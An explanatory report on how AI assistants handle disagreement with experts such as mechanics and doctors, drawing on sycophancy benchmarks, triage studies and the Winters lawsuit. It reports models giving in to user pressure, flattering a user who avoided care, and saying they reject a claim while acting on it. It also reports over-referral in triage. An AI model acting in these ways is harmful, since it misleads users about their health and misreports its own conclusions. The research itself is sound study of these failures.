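A user's preference can also change a model's advice gradually. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), simulated caregivers asked for advice about a child, an older parent or an animal, and some wanted a worse treatment than the one the clinical guidelines supported. Among cases that Claude Sonnet 5 had answered properly when the caregiver stated no preference, it gave inappropriate advice in 7% of first replies to caregivers who did state one. That rose to 42% after one follow-up message and 70%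 by the fifth turn, compared with about 19% in conversations of the same length without a stated preference. These caregivers were asking for a treatment, not disputing a diagnosis, but a driver who keeps hoping for the cheaper repair exerts the same kind of pressure.

### Pressure against a picture

Older image models often accepted a user's wrong opinion, even though they could look at the picture again. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images, paired with wrong opinions from supposed patients, students or physicians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models tested, gave the user's wrong answer in 46% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Three of the four specialized medical models agreed with wrong opinions more than three quarters of the time.

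Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are more susceptible to opinions that sound authoritative, but individual models did not always fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 followed a student who cited a senior figure in 67% of cases and a patient who had looked things up online in 63%, but an overconfident physician in only 50%. The benchmark exaggerates how often ordinary users would sway a model, because the researchers kept the prompts that had worked best in early trials.

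Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 items on which pressure had already made some model abandon a correct answer. Sixteen models changed their correct answers 55% of the time on average, and medical specialist models 70.5% of the time. Because of this selection, the absolute figures are a poor guide to everyday use, but the comparison is consistent with the findings from EchoBench and ROUNDS that medical training doesn't reliably protect a model from giving in to pressure. MedGemma-27B is a counterexample, since it resisted pressure better than its general-purpose base model in the test with doubting patients.

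Reading images more accurately may not protect an assistant from pressure to defer either. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, told six small models that a senior radiologist, a panel of five, or official guidelines disagreed with them. Qwen3-VL-8B was the least prone to describing things that weren't in the image, yet it never held out against all three kinds of pressure. IDEFICS2-8B, which held out most often on two of the three sets of images, described more things that weren't there. Six models of similar size are too few to establish a general trade-off, but they show that an assistant can describe a photo accurately and still change its answer under pressure.

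A document can make a model more or less likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small models yes-or-no questions about scans, then had a user dispute the correct answers. In half of the conversations, the user attached a forged prescription that stated the wrong answer. With one script, the forgery increased the share of correct answers abandoned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46% to 90%. With another, it reduced the share abandoned by Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51%, perhaps because the suspicious document prompted the model to re-examine the scan.

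Ping and colleagues found a similar split with invented journal articles and guidelines. Citing these sources made models more likely to accept a false claim that came with the first question, but less likely to accept one raised after they had answered. The models' written reasoning also included closer scrutiny of the sources when the claim came after their answer.

Models sometimes followed a document they had criticized. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the forged prescription while still giving the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched its answer. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote that the prescription "does not override the visual evidence in the CT scan", which clearly showed both kidneys, but still gave the prescription's answer.

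### What prompts can and can't fix

Lopez and colleagues tested three prompt changes on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first described the user as an inexperienced clinician, the second added a sentence to the clinician's notes beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", and the third combined the two. Without these changes, misleading notes lowered the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each change eliminated that drop, and none reduced the benefit of good notes.

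The changes also made the models repeat fewer harmful steps. On average across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to about 1%. The changes helped less with potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once before the changes, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the new prompts.

These prompts suit a test in which the clinician may well be mistaken. A developer who described every mechanic as inexperienced would make the assistant undervalue the good ones. It would be more accurate to tell the assistant how confident the expert is. If the mechanic said the pump was her first guess, the user should include that.

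Running the model many times and keeping only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs also helped. On average across the 21 configurations, the share of potentially fatal steps that remained fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while the filter kept about 73% of the helpful steps. But it can't remove bad advice that a model repeats in most runs, and GPT-4o still recommended 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

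For images, Xu and colleagues propose a prompt called VIPER. It tells the model to first summarize the objective evidence, leaving out criticism, appeals to authority and claims of consensus. The model must then use that summary to answer, citing what it saw before it gives its conclusion. GPT-4o resisted such pressure in 69% of cases with VIPER, compared with 27% when told to reason step by step. Claude 3 Opus reached only 29% with VIPER, and the medical model MedDR did worse with it (35%) than with step-by-step reasoning (56%).

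VIPER works by discarding the expert's opinion, which does no harm when the opinion is always wrong. An assistant dealing with a real plumber should keep her measurements and observations in the summary and consider her verdict separately.

### A procedure for changing the diagnosis

Suppose a user sends a video of a refrigerator that no longer cools and has frost on its back panel. He adds that a technician in his kitchen blames the fan.

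The assistant should first record what it would conclude from the video alone, for example a 70% chance that the defrost heater has failed, 20% for the fan and 10% for the defrost timer. Telling the model to ignore the technician isn't enough, because when Lopez and colleagues told models to work independently, the models still copied the clinician. It is safer for the developer to run the model on the video separately, without the technician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar "model-first" order for clinicians who use models that conform easily.

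An assistant that records its diagnosis first can still abandon it when challenged. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, models gave in 7.0% of the time when the challenge came after their answer, and 2.5% of the time when the false claim came with the question. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that were initially correct. The recorded diagnosis is useful mainly for comparison with the final one.

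Next, the assistant should ask what the technician found. Until she answers, it has only her verdict. If she would be twice as likely to blame the fan when the fan was at fault as when something else was, the probability that the heater is at fault would fall from 70% to 58%.

Suppose the user replies that the technician measured the heater's resistance and found it normal. If a failed heater gives a normal reading 5% of the time and a working one does so 95% of the time, the probability that the heater is at fault falls from 70% to 11%, while the fan rises to 59% and the timer to 30%. The assistant's diagnosis was probably wrong, but the measurement doesn't prove the technician right, because it counts against the heater and not against the timer. A model that simply adopted her verdict would overlook the 30% chance that the timer is at fault.

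Later messages call for different responses, depending on what they add:

| Message | What is new | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The technician says again, more firmly, that it's the fan | Nothing, unless she has checked something since | Keep the estimate |
| She has repaired refrigerators for 30 years | Information about her accuracy | Give her verdict more weight |
| The fan doesn't turn when the compressor runs | A finding | Update on the finding, and count her verdict only for what it adds |
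| The user doubts the assistant's answer but gives no reason | Very little | Look at the video again, and change the answer only if the second look shows something |
| The user would rather not pay for a fan | A fact about cost | Change the advice if necessary, but not the diagnosis |

A model that tends to stick to its first answer, as GPT-5 did with reasoning on, may need a different approach. The developer could start a fresh run with the video and the resistance reading, but without the earlier diagnosis or the technician's verdict. Neither her authority nor the model's first answer would then influence the new diagnosis, although none of these studies tried this.

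Finally, the assistant should say what changed in its diagnosis and why. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analyzed 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged an answer. The models apologized to, praised or sided with the user in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Even when they apologized outright, they kept the claim 59% of the time. A user who reads "you're right, I'm sorry" may therefore think the diagnosis has changed when it hasn't.

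In the refrigerator case, the assistant can say that it suspected the heater because of the frost, that the normal resistance reading makes a failed heater unlikely, and that the fan is now the most likely cause, though the timer is still possible. If it changed its diagnosis only because the technician said so, it should say that. It should also check that the part it recommends matches its new diagnosis, since models sometimes say they reject a claim and then act on it anyway.

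## Deciding whether to ask, test, warn or defer

Once an assistant has estimated a probability, it still has to decide what to suggest. In the coolant example, the assistant gave a leaking hose a 32% chance after a mechanic had tested the water pump and blamed it. The mechanic is probably right, but whether the driver should buy a pump today also depends on what the pump and another test would cost, and on what could happen if he keeps driving with a leak.

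The assistant has six main options:

| Option | Example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Request another view | A photo of the pump from below, with the engine cold | The missing evidence is visible and the user can reach it safely |
| Have the user ask the expert something | "Did you see coolant coming out of the pump itself?" | The expert may already know the answer |
| Propose a test that separates the two diagnoses | Pressurize the cooling system and see where it drips | The test is cheap compared with the repair |
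| Suggest a second professional | Another garage | The repair is expensive or irreversible, and it can wait |
| Warn at once | "Stop driving if the temperature gauge climbs" | Waiting could injure someone or do serious damage |
| Accept the expert's view | Replace the pump | No remaining check is worth its price |

### What a check is worth

Suppose a new pump costs $600, a new hose costs $60, and a $30 pressure test would show for certain which one is leaking. If the driver buys the pump without the test, he has a 32% chance of wasting $600. The test prevents that, so on average it saves him 0.32 × $600 = $192, or $162 after subtracting the price of the test.

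The test breaks even when the chance of a hose leak is $30/$600, or 5%. At 3% it would save only $18 on average, less than it costs, so the driver should replace the pump without testing. At 10% it would save $60, so the assistant can be 90% sure the mechanic is right and still recommend the test.

This also means the assistant often doesn't need a very accurate probability. If it was overconfident and the true chance of a hose leak is 15%, the test is still worth $90. Any figure above 5% leads to the same advice.

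Real tests sometimes miss the fault. If the pressure test detects a leaking hose only 80% of the time and never gives a false positive, the average saving falls to about $154 and the break-even point rises to 6.25%. A test is worth nothing if the driver would buy the pump whatever the result, as would probably be the case with another photo of the same whitish crust.

The $192 is the saving compared with buying the pump right away. The driver could instead replace the hose first because it is so cheap, even though it is the less likely source of the leak. He would then spend $468 on average, compared with $619 if he starts with the pump and $457 if he starts with the test. The test is still the best choice, but only by $11. These figures assume that the leak does no harm in the meantime, and an overheated engine could cost far more than a pump.

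### Getting a model to ask for another view

A new photo is often the easiest check available, but models rarely ask for one. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on questions that couldn't be answered from the image provided, for example because blocks hid the object. The models could guess, say they didn't know, or ask the user for help, such as moving the blocks. GPT-5.2 identified none of the hidden objects and almost never asked for the blocks to be moved, even though that request was on its list of possible answers.

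Some smaller models asked more often, but De Min and colleagues attribute this to the models being less likely to say "I don't know", not to their understanding the problem better. Hints that help was available led to more requests but only slightly better accuracy. Using reinforcement learning to reward a model for useful requests worked better. The model improved substantially, including on kinds of images it hadn't trained on.

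The assistant also has to know whether it needs another look at the scene or an answer from the user. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, built a robot that can move its camera, ask the user a question, or pick up an object. In two of their nine scenarios, the object the user wanted was outside the first camera view. The robot found it by looking elsewhere, while methods that kept the camera still could only choose among objects already in view. In some other scenarios, asking the user worked as well as moving the camera. Each method had only one trial per scenario, so the results illustrate the approach more than they measure its reliability. But an assistant that asks the driver only "hose or pump?" is limited in the same way as the fixed camera, because it can't discover a leaking radiator that nobody photographed.

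Asking for more evidence is also different from deferring to a professional, though many tests count both as abstaining. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested them separately. It gave three models 200 medical case descriptions containing between 25% and 100% of the available findings. Each model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more finding, or defer to a clinician. In 137 cases, the three models did not all choose the same action. When the description was complete, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for another finding half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had no information about how much evidence remained, so Qwen's requests weren't absurd, but a user with nothing more to report would get neither a diagnosis nor a referral.

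Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after getting the finding it had asked for, and 57% of the time after getting a random one. This difference may be due to chance, and the effect on accuracy was even less clear. A model may therefore become more likely to give a diagnosis after asking a question without becoming more accurate.

Simply telling models to ask questions can make them less accurate, according to *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026). The paper describes a system that uses disagreements about the diagnosis to choose its follow-up questions. This approach would suit an assistant whose diagnosis differs from a mechanic's, since it already has a disagreement to ask about.

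### Consulting a second professional

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a rule for hospitals. If a diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge, another physician should give an opinion. If the AI agrees, the physician can go ahead.

They argue that two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, while an AI can do neither. They compare the AI to a reliable colleague who disagrees with a physician and then dies before they can discuss the case. The physician shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison fits today's assistants less well than the diagnostic software of 2021, since today's assistants can give reasons and respond to objections, but they still can't take responsibility if the patient comes to harm.

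In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justifying too, because an AI and a physician may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. If another physician also had to review every agreement, using AI would slow diagnosis. They are right that agreement can be misleading, especially when both sides have relied on the same photo. Still, in the earlier example of an independent expert, the two sides were right 96% of the time when they agreed, and neither was right more than 59% of the time when they disagreed. If there is time for only one extra opinion, it should go to a case where the two sides disagree.

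Delay is a more serious problem. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism) and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient. Finding a second physician takes time the patient may not have, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment, such as clot-dissolving drugs. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the first physician could instead treat the AI's advice as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps settle on a short course of blood thinners.

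Kempt and Nagel concede that their rule gives up some of AI's speed and does nothing about the shortage of experts. Where there are no doctors, they think the need for a diagnosis outweighs their concerns about responsibility. They also warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that physicians might look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it, which would hide the disagreement the rule depends on.

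Outside a hospital, the user usually has to find and pay the second expert. Suppose another mechanic charges $120 and is as accurate as the first, and their mistakes are independent. Her opinion would save the driver about $47 on average after her fee, compared with buying the pump right away, while the pressure test would save $162. If he also had to pay for a tow truck, he would probably lose money. A second professional makes more sense for a $5,000 engine rebuild or a tooth extraction, where a mistake is expensive or permanent and a week's delay does little harm.

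### When one mistake is much worse than the other

The same calculation can justify a warning about something that probably isn't happening. Suppose a tenant notices a faint smell in her kitchen, and a handyman there says it's the drain. Taking his opinion into account, the assistant gives a gas leak a 3% chance. If a false alarm would cost $100 in time and trouble, and ignoring a real leak would do $50,000 of harm on average, a warning is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. The assistant should therefore tell the tenant to go outside and call the gas company. These costs are guesses, but even if the harm were only a tenth as large, the threshold would be 2%, which is still below the estimated chance of a leak.

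The same caution applies to blood clots. Pozzi and colleagues put the mortality of untreated pulmonary embolism at up to 30%. If a patient has a 2% chance of having one, their risk of dying from it untreated is up to 6 in 1,000. That risk justifies an urgent examination but not blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. Some very small clots may not need treatment even after doctors have found them. So the assistant should require a much higher probability of a clot to recommend treatment than to recommend an examination.

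Unequal harms also affect which question to ask first. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a medical AI that chooses follow-up questions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty about the diagnosis. Suppose a patient with a sore calf has a 49% chance of one kind of muscle strain, a 49% chance of another and a 2% chance of a clot. A question that tells the two strains apart would provide about 0.98 bits of information (a coin flip provides one bit), while a question that settles whether there is a clot would provide only 0.14. But if both strains just need rest, telling them apart wouldn't change the treatment, and finding a clot might save the patient's life.

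### Contradicting caution and contradicting reassurance

An assistant needs much better evidence to talk someone out of a precaution than to talk them into one. Suppose a doctor tells a man with chest pain to go to the hospital, and the assistant is 95% sure that he has strained a muscle. If it persuades him to stay home, there is a 5% chance that he misses treatment for something dangerous. Suppose instead that the doctor diagnoses a strained muscle and the assistant sees a 5% chance of a heart attack. If it persuades him to go to the hospital, he will probably lose an evening. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and in both the assistant should advise him to go. It can still tell him that a strained muscle is more likely.

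A reassuring expert deserves more trust if she has done a test that rules out the danger, so the assistant should ask what she checked. If the man has already had a heart tracing and blood tests, the 5% may drop below the level that justifies a warning. AI advice that keeps pushing patients towards tests also has downsides.

Following the more alarming opinion is sometimes the riskier choice. An operation has its own risks and can't be undone, even if the surgeon recommending it sounds cautious. If the condition is stable, it may be safer to question her advice and wait a week for a second opinion. The assistant should consider which mistake the user could correct later.

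### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within days of the launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave them 960 replies. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had already determined the right answers.

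ChatGPT Health wrongly told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of the 64 replies about clear emergencies (52%). This rate doesn't represent emergencies in general, because the replies covered only two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Of the 33 errors, 28 were about the asthma attack. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 replies.

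The asthma errors are still worrying, because ChatGPT Health had the evidence it needed. In one explanation, it identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It seems to have waited for proof of an emergency, when the possibility of one was enough reason to seek emergency care.

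It made the opposite mistake with minor complaints, recommending a doctor in 83 of 128 replies (65%) to patients who could have stayed home. Adding measurements such as laboratory results reduced the rate of these false alarms from 95% to 34%. The measurements didn't help with the emergencies, where the error rate was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that may be due to chance.

In borderline cases, mentioning another person's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", also raised the share of replies with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. A friend's guess is very weak evidence, so most of these changes were probably unjustified. The researchers didn't test reassurance from a professional who had examined the patient.

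OpenAI said the test didn't represent how people use ChatGPT (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, NPR). According to DHInsights, the company welcomed the research but said ChatGPT Health is meant for longer conversations, in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. This is a fair criticism of a test that demanded one of four answers after a single message. But follow-up questions wouldn't obviously have helped in the asthma case, because the warning sign was already in the description.

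Real conversations can also go worse than a clean test. Riddle describes an Oxford study in which volunteers discussed invented medical problems with chatbots, and only 43% then chose the right next step. One volunteer wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the AI told them to go to the emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, and the AI recommended aspirin and staying home. Asking how bad the headache was might have prevented this mistake. OpenAI responded that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT.

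Newer models seem to do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the drop from 52% in that study to 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is not an exact measure of progress.

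An assistant can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to the hospital. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time and generally recognized the emergencies. But half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a model that always recommended the emergency department would have caught them all and been right half the time. Tests therefore also need plenty of harmless cases.

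### The Winters lawsuit

In July 2026, a Florida pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The details of the advice below are allegations from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

Winters became so dizzy during a sermon on June 8, 2025 that he had to stop. Emergency staff examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. Two days later he was on the floor, too dizzy to walk. He sent ChatGPT a photo showing how far away the recliner was. ChatGPT explained how to get back to it but did not tell him to seek immediate help. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT praised his choice as brave and "physiologically sound".

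When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT told him it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His doctors concluded that it developed because he had moved so little, and that smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Winters wants damages and wants OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors consider it safe.

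Until the embolism, the AI was reassuring Winters remotely rather than overruling an expert on the spot. According to the complaint, relatives and church members urged him to get medical care, while the emergency staff had told him he seemed stable. He alleges that ChatGPT directly contradicted professionals afterwards by encouraging him to avoid the rehabilitation program his doctors had recommended and dismissing the advice of his wife, a registered nurse, as "pressure".

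The emergency staff's opinion also applied only to his condition on June 8. They couldn't have taken into account five weeks in a recliner or a new pain in his groin. If the allegations are accurate, either was a good reason for ChatGPT to tell him to get examined again, even if the staff were right in June.

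## Wording the disagreement

An assistant that has good grounds to question an expert's diagnosis has to tell the user, and how it words the disagreement affects what the user and the expert do next.

### How people react to AI advice

The largest experiment on this took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) offered patients a medical chatbot before about half of 11,666 outpatient visits, chosen at random. Patients with access used it before only 17% of their visits, but access still lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot, *Directional AI Advice* estimates a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing.

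Both changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without warning 94.5% of the time. It also usually brought up drugs and tests before the patient did. Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recommended tests much more freely than drugs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, because a company risks more by recommending a drug than a blood test. They can't say whether the patients were better off, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful.

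The patients also seemed a little less willing to follow their doctors. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of those with access to the chatbot intended to comply fully, compared with 90% of the others. They were also slightly less likely to be very satisfied (83.3%, compared with about 86%). Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records showed no difference in how many bought their medicines or completed their tests. The chatbot gave its advice before the doctor had made a diagnosis, so it wasn't contradicting anyone. Chen and colleagues expect similar effects in the skilled trades, but they tested this only in medicine.

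Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults talked about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex," a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, and a second chatbot then agreed or disagreed. When the second chatbot disagreed, participants thought the medical question was less certain and the doctor lazier, but only if Dr. Alex had seemed human to them.

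A hardworking doctor and an AI can disagree for good reasons, so it would be strange to conclude from a disagreement that the doctor is lazy. The researchers suggest giving those reasons, for example that the AI learned mostly from white Western patients and this patient is from somewhere else.

Reasons can mislead too, especially when the reader can't check them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. Laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, and primary care doctors listed possible skin diseases, which was harder. Laypeople trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Doctors caught the AI's errors and did best when they saw only its prediction. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks differed, but an assistant that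 disagrees with a mechanic is usually explaining itself to the user, who is less able than the mechanic to judge the explanation. It should therefore give reasons that the user can check or repeat to the mechanic, such as a pressure reading.

Even experts can put too much trust in a wrong answer that seems well supported. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer:

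| Case | No citation seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. Good and bad citations also weren't assigned at random, so some physicians may have called a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, an assistant should cite a source only if it bears on the case at hand. For example, it shouldn't cite an article on how water pumps fail as evidence that a particular pump has failed.

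A correction can also get lost in a long answer. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 health questions from Reddit in which a doctor had corrected a false assumption. On 100 of these, GPT-5 corrected a false assumption in 88% of its answers but still went along with one in 73%. In one example, a 67-year-old with diabetes and a red toe asked how to remove a splinter, when she needed to see a doctor at once. GPT-5 told her not to try it herself if the toe was red, then continued, "That said, here's how to approach this safely".

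Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better than GPT-5, correcting 78% of the false assumptions and going along with 60%. When the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 still went along with 60% and Claude with 33%. Both models now have successors, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model. An assistant should state its disagreement in the first two sentences, and if it thinks a toe needs a doctor today, it should not also explain how to treat it with tweezers.

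It also seems to help if the assistant mentions the advice it disagrees with. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore, India, transcripts from two chatbots. One followed medical guidelines, while the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most participants preferred the second. For another 100 people, they added a short note to the correct advice, explaining for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. Preferences then shifted toward the correct advice.

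### The parts of a good message

A useful message about a disagreement has six parts. In the earlier example of the coolant leak, the assistant suspected a hose until a mechanic tested the water pump and blamed that instead. It could tell the driver:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What the assistant sees | "Your photo shows a whitish crust on the radiator hose." |
| What it can't see | "I can't see the pump, or the system under pressure." |
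| Its diagnosis and confidence | "I'd give the hose about a 30% chance, so your mechanic is probably right about the pump." |
| What the expert may know | "She may have seen coolant coming out of the pump." |
| What would settle it | "Ask her where it came out. If she isn't sure, a $30 pressure test should show you." |
| What to do meanwhile | "Don't drive if the temperature gauge climbs, and don't open the radiator cap while the engine is hot." |

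The 30% is the assistant's estimate after hearing from the mechanic. If the assistant gave the 80% it had reached from the photo alone, the driver would think it had considered the mechanic's test and dismissed it.

The part about what the expert may know is the easiest to forget. It gives the driver an innocent explanation for the disagreement, which may keep him from deciding that his mechanic is lazy or dishonest. He also learns from it what would change the assistant's mind. If the mechanic says she watched coolant drip from the pump, he doesn't need to ask the assistant again to know that the matter is probably settled.

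The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches hospital staff a similar sequence for objecting to a colleague's decision. According to AHRQ's *Section 1: Overview of Mutual Support Key Concepts and Tools*, the speaker opens the conversation, states the concern, states the problem, offers a solution and reaches agreement on the next step. The sequence has no step for saying what the speaker can't see. An assistant working from a photo needs that step, though a nurse at the bedside may not.

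A general disclaimer, such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult a professional", can't replace any of the six parts. The driver has already consulted a professional, and she disagrees with the assistant. The disclaimer is also the same whether the assistant is 95% sure or guessing, so it can't help him choose between the two diagnoses. The chatbot in Sichuan prominently reminded patients throughout the conversation that their doctors' recommendations should come first, yet the patients still reported less intention to comply. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version without the reminder, so the patients' intention to comply might have been even lower without it.

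### Numbers or words

"Likely" and "possible" sound more natural than percentages, but people disagree about what they mean. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such words and whether they prefer them to numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), two papers on how language models express doubt, bring together further measurements:

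| Expression | How people read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% on average | Andreadis and colleagues |
| Likely | 55% to 85% for the middle half of readers in one study | *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* |
| Possible | 17% to 89%, with an average of 42% | *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* |
| Common | Averages between 34% and 71%, depending on the study | Andreadis and colleagues |
| Not likely | 21% on average | *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* |
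| Rare | Averages between 7% and 21%, depending on the study | Andreadis and colleagues |

On European drug labels, "rare" means a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Laypeople take it to mean about 10% on average, which is at least 100 times too high. If an assistant says a blood clot is "possible", one patient may take that to mean a remote chance and another a near certainty.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that "likely" could mean at least a 50% chance to one person and at least 75% to another, though each person is fairly consistent apart from effects of context. The same person may still read a word differently in different cases, because people assume a higher probability when the event is common. "It's likely the battery" may therefore sound surer than "it's likely the wiring harness", even if the assistant means 70% both times.

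Politeness can also cause errors. Andreadis and colleagues mention a study in which polite speakers generally conveyed lower risks than less polite ones. An assistant trying to be tactful about a doctor's diagnosis could easily turn a 30% chance into "a small possibility". It would be better for the assistant to give the number and show tact in how it talks about the doctor.

Most people seem to want a number. In 10 of the 12 samples asked about format, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. When a message uses both, their order also matters, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. It describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which people gave the most weight to whichever came first. Their answers to "unlikely (20% chance)" tended toward the extreme end of the range, as they did for "unlikely"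 alone, while answers to "20% chance (unlikely)" fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one.

Publishing a table that defines probability words is probably not enough. US intelligence guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such guidelines. An assistant should put the number in the sentence itself and round it, since "32%" suggests more precision than a photo allows. "About a 30% chance" is precise enough for deciding whether to pay for a $30 test.

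The assistant also has to interpret the expert's words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which language models translated probability words into numbers much as people do, except that a model's own beliefs about a claim distorted the numbers. If a mechanic says that the pump is "probably" at fault, an assistant that suspects the hose might read this as a lower probability than she meant. The user can ask her how many cars out of ten with these symptoms would have a bad pump.

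### Speaking up in cockpits and hospitals

Pilots and nurses have long had to object when a captain or surgeon seems about to make a mistake. Their training programs teach them to begin mildly and become more forceful if nothing changes.

CUS stands for three statements made in order: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", with the reason, and "This is a safety issue". In an example from AHRQ's *Tool: CUS*, a labor-ward nurse says she is concerned and gives the patient's latest readings. She then says she is uncomfortable with a worrying pattern in the baby's heart rate, and finally that the patient's safety is at risk. Some hospitals use CUSS, which adds "stop".

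PACE has four steps, which *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* gives as probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. Suppose an assistant is watching live video as a mechanic prepares to slide under a car, and it can see a jack but no stands. It might say:

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Is the car on stands, or only on the jack?" |
| Alert | "I can see only the jack. If it slips, the car will come down." |
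| Challenge | "Please don't go under until the stands are in." |
| Emergency action | "Stop. Get out from under the car." |

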